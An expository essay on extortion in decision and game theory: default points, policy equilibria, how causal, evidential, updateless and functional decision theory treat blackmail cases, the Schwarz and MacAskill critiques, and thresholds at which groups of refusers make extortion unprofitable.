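# Acausal cooperation and coalitions against extortion

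## What extortion is, and why refusing it can take a group

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who have no contact and coordinate only because each can reason about how the other will act. A coalition against extortion is a set of agents whose policies together make extortion unprofitable, whether or not they communicate. Whether agents who never meet could form such a coalition is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Philosophers and economists developed most of the tools in these fields, but much of the debate about extortion itself has taken place on the web forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

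Extortion means demanding something by threatening a harm that the extorter would not otherwise inflict and would be worse off for inflicting. The target is the agent who receives the demand. Many of the forum posts call this "blackmail", although in ordinary English that word refers more narrowly to a threat to reveal a secret.

Tobias Baumann gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has, at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. Pressing the button gains her nothing, and she wouldn't press it if she had no prospect of getting money from Bob.

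In a case from the comments under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a 2010 post by Vladimir Nesov, someone who enjoys blowing up cars asks for $10,000 to spare one. The car's owner would probably call that extortion too, but the definition used here excludes it because a reputation for refusing would not deter the person making the threat. He enjoys the explosion for its own sake, so he has a motive to cause it whether or not anybody pays.

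### The default point

*Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions need a baseline against which someone is worse or better off. That baseline is the default point, which is what would happen if the parties had no dealings.

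Stuart Armstrong, who argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that little separates extortion from a trade offer apart from the default point, has drawn extortion as a short tree of moves. The extorter can leave things at the default or make a threat. If the threat comes, the target surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the extorter carries out the threat or lets it drop. The tree describes extortion when the outcomes rank in a certain way, and Baumann's figures fit:

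- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter (Alice gains $1,000). Otherwise the threat would have no point.
- Surrender leaves the target worse off than the default (Bob loses $1,000).
- Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than dropping it, and worse off than the default (Alice loses $500).
- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default (Bob loses $10,000).

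All but one of these conditions mention the default, and changing the default can turn extortion into trade even when the game tree stays the same. Suppose a flood is coming that will destroy Bob's $10,000, and Alice owns a pump that can hold the water back and costs $500 to run. She asks for $1,000. As before, Bob loses $1,000 if he agrees and $10,000 if he doesn't. But he would have lost the full $10,000 if the two had never dealt with each other, so Alice is offering him a trade that leaves him $9,000 better off. If the flood would also ruin $600 worth of Alice's own goods, she would have run the pump anyway to protect them, and her demand for $1,000 is extortion. Bob's choice is the same in both cases, so to tell which one he is in, he has to know what Alice would have done if she had no prospect of being paid.

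This is why "never give in to extortion" is hard to state exactly. Nesov objects that the rule relies on intuition for most of the hard work, which is sorting cases into "blackmail" and "trade", and makes only the easy step explicit. By the time a target has to decide, the threat has already arrived and the default is no longer available. An agent that considers only the remaining payoffs cannot tell blackmail from trade, and, as Nesov notes, abstaining from harm then looks exactly like doing good. The extorter appears to be giving the target an intact car.

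There are several proposed definitions of the default. Baumann suggests "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility", but admits that this is vague. Taken literally, it would make extortion the default against a target who pays, since extorting that target maximises the extorter's utility. A commenter on Nesov's post avoids this problem by asking what the other party would do if it did not regard the target as someone who responds to incentives. This gives the right answer for the pump, but the same commenter pointed out that it creates a bad incentive. If targets pay for offers and refuse threats, an extorter has a reason to turn itself into an agent that really would do the harm even with no prospect of payment, so that its threats pass as offers.

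Philosophers met a similar difficulty in ethics. Kiener retells Robert Nozick's 1969 case of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick settled the case by asking which course of events the recipient would prefer, and critics objected to giving the recipient's preference that role. Harry Frankfurt objected to the comparison with the normal course of events itself. A teaching handout, also called *Coercion* (2026), gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's replacement, the "subtraction baseline", is close to the default point defined above.

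Some cases stay disputed under any of these. One commenter observed that when firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. Baumann gives the awkward case of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. Technically, the law extorts help from an egoist who would otherwise have walked past, but most people are glad to have it.

Judging from that thread, I think a more useful way to distinguish extortion from trade is to look at what a reputation brings. People known to accept good trades attract more traders, which they want, while people known to give in to threats attract more threats. One commenter made the point in terms of third parties, noting that you lose out when a trader goes to someone else but are relieved when an extorter does. This isn't an exact definition either, but it shifts attention from a single payment to the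 general policy behind it.

### A game between policies

A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in every situation it may meet. A refuser is an agent whose policy is to reject extortion even when the extorter will carry out the threat. Treating Baumann's example as a choice of policies gives each side two options. Alice either always threatens, and presses the button if Bob refuses, or never threatens. Bob either always pays when threatened or always refuses. With the default counted as zero, the results are these:

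| | Bob always pays | Bob always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice always threatens** | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |
| **Alice never threatens** | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own policy while the other side's stays the same. In one equilibrium, Alice threatens and Bob pays. Alice would give up $1,000 by stopping, and Bob would lose $10,000 instead of $1,000 by refusing. In the other, Alice never threatens and Bob would refuse if she did. Alice would lose $500 by starting to threaten, and Bob would gain nothing by becoming a payer, since nobody threatens him. The remaining two pairs are not equilibria. If Bob would pay but Alice doesn't threaten, she could gain $1,000 by threatening. If she threatens and he refuses, each could do better by switching.

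So the payoffs alone do not settle who wins, and better prediction does not obviously settle it either. Baumann considers agents who can read and simulate each other perfectly. Alice might foresee that Bob will refuse and leave him alone, but she might just as well visibly commit to pressing the button, in which case Bob foresees this and gives in. Baumann finds "no obvious solution even in this special case".

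The equilibrium in which Bob refuses is less robust than the one in which he pays, though. In the table, paying costs Bob $9,000 less than refusing if Alice threatens, and the two policies give him the same outcome if she doesn't. Paying therefore weakly dominates refusing, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Refusing does as well as paying only if Alice is certain not to threaten, so any small chance that she threatens regardless makes paying the better policy. A target who takes the extorter's behaviour as given has no reason to adopt a policy of refusing.

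The reason to refuse has to come from the policy's effect on whether threats arrive at all. Suppose a payer receives the threat with probability *p* and a refuser with probability *r*. The payer expects to lose $1,000 × *p* and the refuser $10,000 × *r*, so refusing is the better policy only when *r* is less than a tenth of *p*.

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing, so he may doubt that she would do it. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst of nuclear strategy, described much the same two-by-two game in a 1959 lecture, with a victim who resists or complies and a threatener who accepts or punishes. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) observes that a threat has a built-in implausibility because it is costly to carry out. The table gives Alice a policy and not just a threat because she needs Bob to believe she will go through with it.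 One of Ellsberg's methods for achieving this was to bind oneself irrevocably. *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises between states, adds that threats are expensive when they fail, whereas promises are expensive when they succeed, so an extorter whose targets all pay never spends the $500.

Both sides, then, want to be known for a policy that looks foolish when they have to act on it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes an advantage, and his first example is blackmail. Whether refusing really is irrational depends on what one thinks a choice should achieve.

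### Causes, evidence and Newcomb's problem

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, while one following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. The two agents nearly always choose the same act, since an act is usually good news because it causes something good. The standard exception is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb.

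An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

An agent following CDT reasons that its choice can't change whether the money is in the box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. An agent following EDT compares the payoffs it should expect given each choice. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that it takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both, so it takes one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dispute that followed. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that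 the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

According to the same entry, a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate in advance a *disposition* to take one box, since the disposition causes the favourable prediction, and still maintain that the act of one-boxing is irrational. Likewise, if Bob can make himself a refuser before Alice decides whether to threaten him, and she can tell, CDT gives him a good reason to do it. But if the threat has already arrived and he has made no binding commitment, CDT recommends paying.

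EDT helps Bob less than the comparison with Newcomb's problem might suggest. Suppose Alice threatens only those she predicts will pay, and her predictions are right with probability *a*. If Bob chooses a policy beforehand, he should refuse if $10,000 × (1 − *a*) is less than $1,000 × *a*, which is true when *a* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. But if he decides only after reading Alice's demand, he already knows that she has threatened him, so refusing is no longer evidence that she won't. He therefore pays $1,000 to avoid losing $10,000, unless his refusal is also evidence about something else he cares about. Updateless and functional decision theory (UDT and FDT) are meant to solve this problem by having the agent evaluate its whole policy, or the output of its decision procedure, instead of the single act.

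The "something else" could be the behaviour of other targets, and a prisoner's dilemma shows how that link can be *acausal*. Two isolated players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $10 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other does. Now suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. Neither can affect the other, but a twin who cooperates has strong evidence that the other is cooperating too, and can expect about $5, while a twin who defects can expect about $1. Cooperating is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, "auspicious but not efficacious", so EDT favours it and CDT favours defecting.

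If the twins cooperate, their choices match because the same way of thinking produced both, and each twin takes that into account. This cooperation is called acausal because no signal passes between the twins and neither twin's choice affects the other's.

### One refuser among many

So far, Bob has been Alice's only target. Armstrong's post describes what happens when there are more. An extorter with twenty targets has to convince all of them that the threat is serious. If one resists, carrying out the threat against that target keeps the other nineteen paying. With Baumann's figures, the extorter spends $500 on the example and collects $19,000. Armstrong adds that the extorter might actively *want* one target to resist, since twenty half-hearted payers could be worth less than nineteen frightened ones. The refuser loses $10,000 and deters nobody, even if its policy is well known and sincere.

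If all twenty refuse, an extorter who goes ahead spends $10,000 and collects nothing, so an extorter who foresees this makes no threats. Threatening stops being worthwhile at some number of refusers between one and twenty, but that number is hard to reach. Baumann compares measures against extortion in general to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, because every potential target benefits when extortion becomes less profitable, but each would prefer that others bear the burden. Refusal fits this description if the extorter cannot tell beforehand which targets will refuse. A target who secretly intends to pay then benefits from the refusers' protection without risking the $10,000.

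People facing this problem in ordinary life can sign a pact, watch each other, and punish whoever breaks it. Agents without contact can't do any of this, but each one's choice might still be evidence about the others', as it was for the twins. A footnote in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* sets acausal situations aside, so Armstrong's argument about the twenty targets leaves this possibility open. It is less secure than the twins' case suggests, because twins are alike in everything, while an extorter's targets may want quite different things and may resemble each other only in how they reason about threats, if even in that.

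When one refuser cannot deter an extorter, can many refuse together without contact or shared values?

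## One agent that is not worth threatening, 1956 to 2020

People asked whether a single target could rationally refuse a threat long before anyone proposed refusing in groups. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay on bargaining that people can gain power over others by limiting their own freedom. If a buyer makes it impossible for himself to pay more than a certain price, the seller must take that price or lose the sale. For a threat, the limit has to be conditional, so the extorter binds himself to do the harm if the target refuses, and only then. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, quote Schelling's remark that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

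A target can bind itself to refuse in the same way, but most have no way to do so. Even if they have resolved to refuse, they can still change their minds when the demand arrives, and Schelling's argument does not settle whether they should.

Derek Parfit took up that situation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb that could destroy the island. He has turned himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when this is bad for him, and he forces the other to work for him. The victim could escape by becoming a threat-ignorer. The man with the bomb would see the change and stop making threats, since an ignored threat would kill them both. Parfit agreed that it would be rational to become a threat-ignorer, but he thought that if the man made a threat anyway, it would be irrational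 to ignore it and be blown up.

He used the example against another philosopher, David Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out. Gauthier later qualified this in "Assure and Threaten" (1994) by adding a test for the moment of action. The agent should continue with the plan only if it still expects to do better than if it had never adopted it. Someone who has received a favour after promising to repay it passes the test by repaying. An extorter whose threat has failed does not pass, because carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never threatened anyone. But the test also counts against a target's refusal to pay. Once Alice has threatened Bob and means it, he will lose $10,000 by keeping to his policy of refusing, whereas without that policy he would have paid $1,000.

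### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

The decision theories developed on LessWrong are meant to make refusal rational at the moment of choice, even for an agent that has made no prior commitment. Before presenting them, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case of "counterfactual blackmail". An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus will activate unless the system pays $100 million within 24 hours. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

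Once the virus is out, a system using CDT would pay $100 million to save $150 million. Yet someone who used CDT to decide what kind of system to build would build one that refuses to pay, because the researcher would leave that system alone. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the system should choose as its designer would, by first finding the best policy and then doing what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Theorists call this "updateless" because the agent chooses a policy without first updating its beliefs on what it has observed.

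Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had made the original proposal on LessWrong. Wei Dai asks his readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code *S* and a string *X* that holds all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output string *Y*. The answer he developed became updateless decision theory (UDT), and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the calculation. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

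EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world. *U*(*E*) is the value of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives that history, supposing that it implements *f*. The agent picks the mapping with the highest total, and when an input arrives, it returns the output that mapping prescribes. For a target of extortion, one possible input is a demand. The agent chooses its answer by considering every history whose likelihood depends on that answer, including those in which no demand comes.

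An agent that chooses a policy can still be worth threatening if it judges policies only by what they cause. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, "retro blackmail", the researcher already holds a copy of the system's original source code. The system can rewrite itself after he has taken the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal reasoner sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because the researcher's prediction depends on what the copied code would do, and nothing the system does now affects the copy. If the copy would pay, the virus is coming, and a system that cannot pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A system that was certain the virus was coming would spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. But the copy is the same program and would face the same choice. If the system rewrites itself to refuse, the copy would too, and the researcher would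 foresee it.

UDT therefore also has the agent suppose, when it considers an output, that its algorithm gives this output everywhere the algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein credit the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently. Yudkowsky made it the core of timeless decision theory (TDT), which he published in 2010. People on the forum already knew of the theory, and Dai says he wrote his own post because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. A TDT agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it carries out. It picks one act based on what it currently knows, while a UDT agent picks an entire policy.

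### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put these ideas into a form that academic philosophers could compare with CDT and EDT. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it.

The theory rests on a relation called subjunctive dependence. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Someone who sees a calculator in Paris add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336 can be fairly sure that a working calculator on the other side of the universe will show the same sum, although no signal passes between them. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, because the distant one would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

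To show that the distinction matters for choice, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument from Yudkowsky's 2010 work. It compares Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, a standard case against EDT in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, before the predictor makes her forecast, and one to give up smoking, before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first, because it causes the predictor to put in the million, but refuse the second, because giving up smoking has no effect on the lesion. So the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent decides in a way that the lesion does not, and an FDT agent takes this dependence into account even when it is too late to make a commitment.

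The three theories then differ in the quantity that the agent maximises:

- EDT: E(*V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, and *a* is the act under consideration. An EDT agent treats the act as one more piece of evidence. The *do* in the other two lines is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable directly, recomputing whatever depends on it, and leaving everything else unchanged. A CDT agent sets its physical act, while an FDT agent sets the output of its decision procedure for the inputs *P* (its beliefs), *G* (a graph of what depends on what) and *x*.

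In the lines for EDT and CDT, the agent takes the observation *x* as a fact about the world and reasons from there. In the line for FDT, *x* only specifies the input for which the agent is setting the procedure's output. The agent can therefore consider that if it answered differently, it might never have observed *x*.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the definition to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she has bound herself much as Schelling described. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving her letter. Her predictions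 are perfect, and the target has now received the letter.

Carl follows CDT, so he holds fixed everything his act does not cause, including the fact that the program is running. If he pays, he loses $1,000, and if he refuses, he loses $1,000,000, so he pays.

Eve, who follows EDT, also pays. She takes the letter as a known fact and compares the losses she expects conditional on each act, which are $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

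Fiona, who follows FDT, considers what her procedure should output for the input "letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer's model of her gives the same output, so the program almost certainly runs and Fiona loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the model's output is also "refuse", so the program almost certainly does not run and she loses almost nothing. She therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who can follow this reasoning never writes to her.

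Fiona could never receive the letter from a perfect predictor, so the case is a real test only if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. A payer always receives the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser receives it 0.09 percent of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900. Refusing is still better, and Fiona refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has predicted her wrongly.

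On these assumptions, refusing costs less than paying only if the error rate is below one in 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona would pay if the rate were 0.011 percent, but this must be a slip, since a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. At 0.11 percent she would lose $1,100, and paying would be better. If the blackmailer also mistakes payers for refusers, at the same rate *e*, a payer expects to lose $1,000 × (1 − *e*) and a refuser $1,000,000 × *e*. Refusing is then better only if *e* is below 1 in 1,001.

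More generally, when the extorter demands *d* and threatens a loss of *h*, refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below *d*/(*d* + *h*). For Bob, who stood to lose ten times what Alice demanded, the threshold was one in eleven. Refusal is therefore harder to justify when the extorter demands less, even to someone who reasons as Fiona does. If the blackmailer wanted $1 instead of $1,000, Fiona should refuse only if the blackmailer would mistake a refuser for a payer less than about once in a million times.

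The blackmailer's own caution does not guarantee this accuracy. She too loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so she has to be more than 99.9 percent sure of payment before she runs the program. But if refusers are rare, she can be that sure without being good at spotting them. Suppose 99 targets in 100 pay, and she misjudges one in twenty payers and one in twenty refusers. She still profits on average. A lone refuser then expects to lose $50,000 and a payer $950, so Fiona would pay.

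### XOR blackmail

Eve and Carl both pay in mechanical blackmail, and in the simpler cases EDT and FDT often recommend the same act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), the article that introduced FDT to the *Journal of Philosophy*, separates them with a different case, XOR blackmail. (XOR means "one or the other but not both".) In Yudkowsky and Soares's description, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Otherwise he sends nothing. The letter explains all this.

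Despite the name, this isn't extortion in the sense used so far, because the writer threatens nothing. He has no effect on whether the house has termites. He only arranges for the homeowner's payment to be evidence that there are none.

That is enough to make Eve pay. Once she has the letter, she is certain that the house is sound if she pays and has termites if she refuses, so she expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. Carl refuses because paying cannot remove termites. Fiona also refuses, because she reasons that changing her procedure's output would change whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites.

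In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the bad news is a scandal that has a 0.4 percent probability and would cost the agent $150 million, and the sender of the letter asks for $100 million. An agent that pays receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million in 99.6 percent of cases and $150 million in the rest, or about $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $150 million only if there is a scandal, or $600,000 on average.

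Defenders of EDT usually answer such examples by saying that an agent who knows her own motives well enough gets no further evidence from her actions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Eve pays even if she knows herself perfectly. She would refuse if she chose her policy before any letter came, because she would see that payers lose an extra $1,000 whenever the house is sound and gain nothing in return. The problem comes from combining evidential reasoning with updating on the letter, and an updateless version of EDT would avoid it.

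| | Carl (CDT) | Eve (EDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma against a twin** | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Newcomb's problem** | takes both boxes | takes one | takes one |
| **Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor** | pays | pays | refuses |
| **XOR blackmail** | refuses | pays | refuses |

### Refusing with the letter in hand

Schwarz refereed an earlier version of the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a secret would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible. You are certain you will never face such a situation again, so refusing sends no useful signal to anyone. Schwarz writes, "Of course you should pay!" FDT recommends refusing because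 someone who refuses would probably not have been threatened. Schwarz asks how this is relevant, since you can no longer choose to avoid the threat. He admits that the two sides have conflicting judgements and that neither can prove its own from neutral premises.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents following FDT do better. Among people who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT lose a dollar and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT does better only if one also counts the cases in which no threat is made. One of the blog's readers replied that those cases should count, because a perfect predictor never threatens people who would refuse, and a good but imperfect one threatens fewer of them than she leaves alone. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents following FDT often do better on average across a population, but he thinks it is fairer to compare how the theories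 do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

Another defender, a LessWrong user called dxu, tried to show that the refuser isn't giving anything up. To predict you, dxu argued, the blackmailer has to consider a hypothetical you who has received the letter. You cannot tell whether you are that hypothetical person, and if you refuse, you probably are. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. dxu's argument has some force if the blackmailer runs a simulation detailed enough to have experiences, but very little if the blackmailer uses rules of thumb, because then there is no second person whom the target might be.

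The moral philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes a starker case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. There are two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there only because she expected you to take the right-hand box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining what she did. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you chose. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because if your decision procedure chose that box, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb in it.

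This violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best outcome when you know for certain what each act will bring. An agent that faces a real threat and refuses to give in violates the same principle, because it knows the outcome of each choice and picks the worse one.

Abram Demski, who has worked on theories of this family, replied at length under MacAskill's post. He argued that a decision problem includes how agents get into it, and that a policy should be judged by its expected value under the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. Taking the left-hand box saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, so by this measure it is the worse policy only if death counts as worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compared someone who finds the bomb in front of him and complains to a gambler who made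 an excellent bet, lost despite enormous odds in his favor, and now calls the bet foolish.

Other commenters who favored UDT were less sure. One pointed out that if the simulation also saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. A purely selfish person should then choose the right-hand box, because a simulation ends whatever it chooses, while a real person burns by taking the left-hand box. UDT cannot give this answer because its agents value whole histories of the world, and so care about their copies as much as themselves. The commenter thought this might be fine for an AI but a problem for people, who do seem to have such selfish values.

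The two sides disagree less about what kind of agent to be than about what to call rational. MacAskill proposes applying CDT to characters as well as acts, so refusing can be the wrong act but come from the right character, which is close to what Parfit said of the threat-ignorer. Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. He would build an agent that cares what happens to others, and he notes that a vengeful agent would rarely face blackmail either. Such an agent refuses because it would rather see both sides ruined than give in. It is the target's counterpart to the man who enjoys blowing up cars, whom no reputation for refusing could deter. Demski objects that the levels ought to agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy chooses the best acts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, calls the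 debate an impasse and recasts the refuser's motive as something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration outside decision theory.

The choice of label often changes little, because a target that foresees a threat can commit in advance to refusing, which is rational under CDT. But in retro blackmail, the extorter's information predates any commitment the target could make, and agents who never meet cannot show each other their commitments. In these cases, it matters whether refusing can be rational without a commitment.

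### When two processes run the same algorithm

Fiona refuses because the blackmailer's prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure. MacAskill doubts that predictions usually work this way. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people two. She can forecast better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm, and FDT would seem to treat the link as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. The objection is serious for extortion because most extorters probably rely on such signs. If an extorter threatens everybody from a town where people usually pay, a resident's refusal does nothing to prevent the threat, so Fiona would pay him, as Carl would.

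Demski partly accepts this, granting that perhaps one should take both boxes when the prediction is that crude. But he suggests that the dependence may come in degrees. If a tenth of all Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they heard as children, and you are one of them, then supposing that you choose differently means supposing that the others in that tenth do too. The predictor's impression of Scots would shift a little, though perhaps not enough to change her forecast.

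MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. If the sign means the same thing abroad as it does here, the two machines compute different functions, but if its meaning is reversed abroad, they compute the same function and write it differently. Nothing inside the machines determines which reading is right. Similarly, whether a blackmailer's model runs your procedure would depend on how somebody chose to interpret the model, and so would whether you should pay her. Demski replies that anyone who thinks of minds as computations already needs such facts, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. That won't persuade someone who rejects this view of minds, and Demski agrees that there is not yet a satisfying account of the matter.

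Even when the blackmailer's model clearly runs the target's procedure, the target has to reason about something impossible. If Fiona's procedure outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 6288 plus 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz notes that mathematicians who suppose a falsehood are prepared to derive anything from it, including contradictions. If agents did the same, they could conclude that paying leads to any result. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes it pays this blackmailer must suppose that it pays every other blackmailer too. The answer could change what the agent should do, since a lifetime of $1,000 payments costs far more than one.

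Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. People also have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. MacAskill thinks this is not enough, and calls FDT in its present form a promissory note. Demski concedes that the problem is "a grave difficulty" and says it would seem damning to him if any rival theory could avoid it, but he believes that none can. Physics is mathematical too, so he thinks a causal theorist who asks what would happen if the world went differently will also end up supposing impossible things. Critics did not readily agree, as he expected. The difficulty is smallest when the extorter openly runs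 a copy of the target's program, and it grows as her method of prediction becomes less like the target's own reasoning.

The defence of refusal also treats the extorter as a fixed part of the environment. In mechanical blackmail, she runs the program only if she predicts payment. If the extorter had committed in advance to running it whatever she predicted, Fiona would have to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, and FDT would recommend paying. Demski claims that UDT is optimal for problems with a single decision-maker, but says this does not extend to games with several players.

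Still, Yudkowsky and Soares give one example of strangers acting as a group. Ten agents can each spend $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they know that all of them follow CDT, nobody votes unless already convinced that the others will. If they know that all of them follow FDT, each sees that the others are reasoning the same way, and they all vote without communicating. But their stakes are identical, and any agent who stays away forfeits the million along with everyone else, whereas a target of extortion who pays while the others refuse may lose nothing by it.

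## Many targets and one extorter, 2014 to 2020

Fiona could refuse because she was the blackmailer's only target. In October 2014, Armstrong asked in *Blackmail, continued* what happens when an extorter threatens a whole group, using plea bargaining in the United States as his example. As he describes it, prosecutors pile up charges and threaten the accused with an absurdly long sentence so that he will plead guilty to something smaller and spare them a trial. The threat works only if defendants believe it, so prosecutors occasionally need someone to turn down the offer, go to trial and get the full sentence. Someone who announces that he'll never take a plea isn't safe from the threat, because prosecutors can use him as the example they need.

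Armstrong described two situations in which a UDT agent should still refuse. If every defendant followed UDT, they would all refuse, and prosecutors would have no reason to threaten anybody. If only some defendants followed UDT, but everyone was perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, the prosecutors would see that punishing the UDT agents had no effect on the other defendants, and would leave them alone. Real defendants and prosecutors are in neither situation, so Armstrong concluded that "even a perfect UDT agent must, it seems, sometimes succumb to blackmail".

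This doesn't conflict with UDT, which recommends whichever policy has the highest expected value. For one target among many, the best policy depends on how many of the others will refuse.

### How many refusers it takes

Suppose Alice makes the threat she made to Bob to everyone in a large group. Each target who pays brings her $1,000, and each who refuses costs her $500 to punish. If a fraction *f* refuses and she can't tell beforehand who they are, she makes a profit as long as

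(1 − *f*) × $1,000 > *f* × $500

Alice breaks even at *f* = 2/3 and loses money above that. With Armstrong's twenty targets, she would make $500 if thirteen refused and lose $1,000 if fourteen did. In general, if the extorter demands *d* from each target and spends *c* on each punishment, extortion stops being profitable when the share of refusers reaches *d*/(*d* + *c*). The formula doesn't include the harm to the target, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to refuse but doesn't affect Alice's profit.

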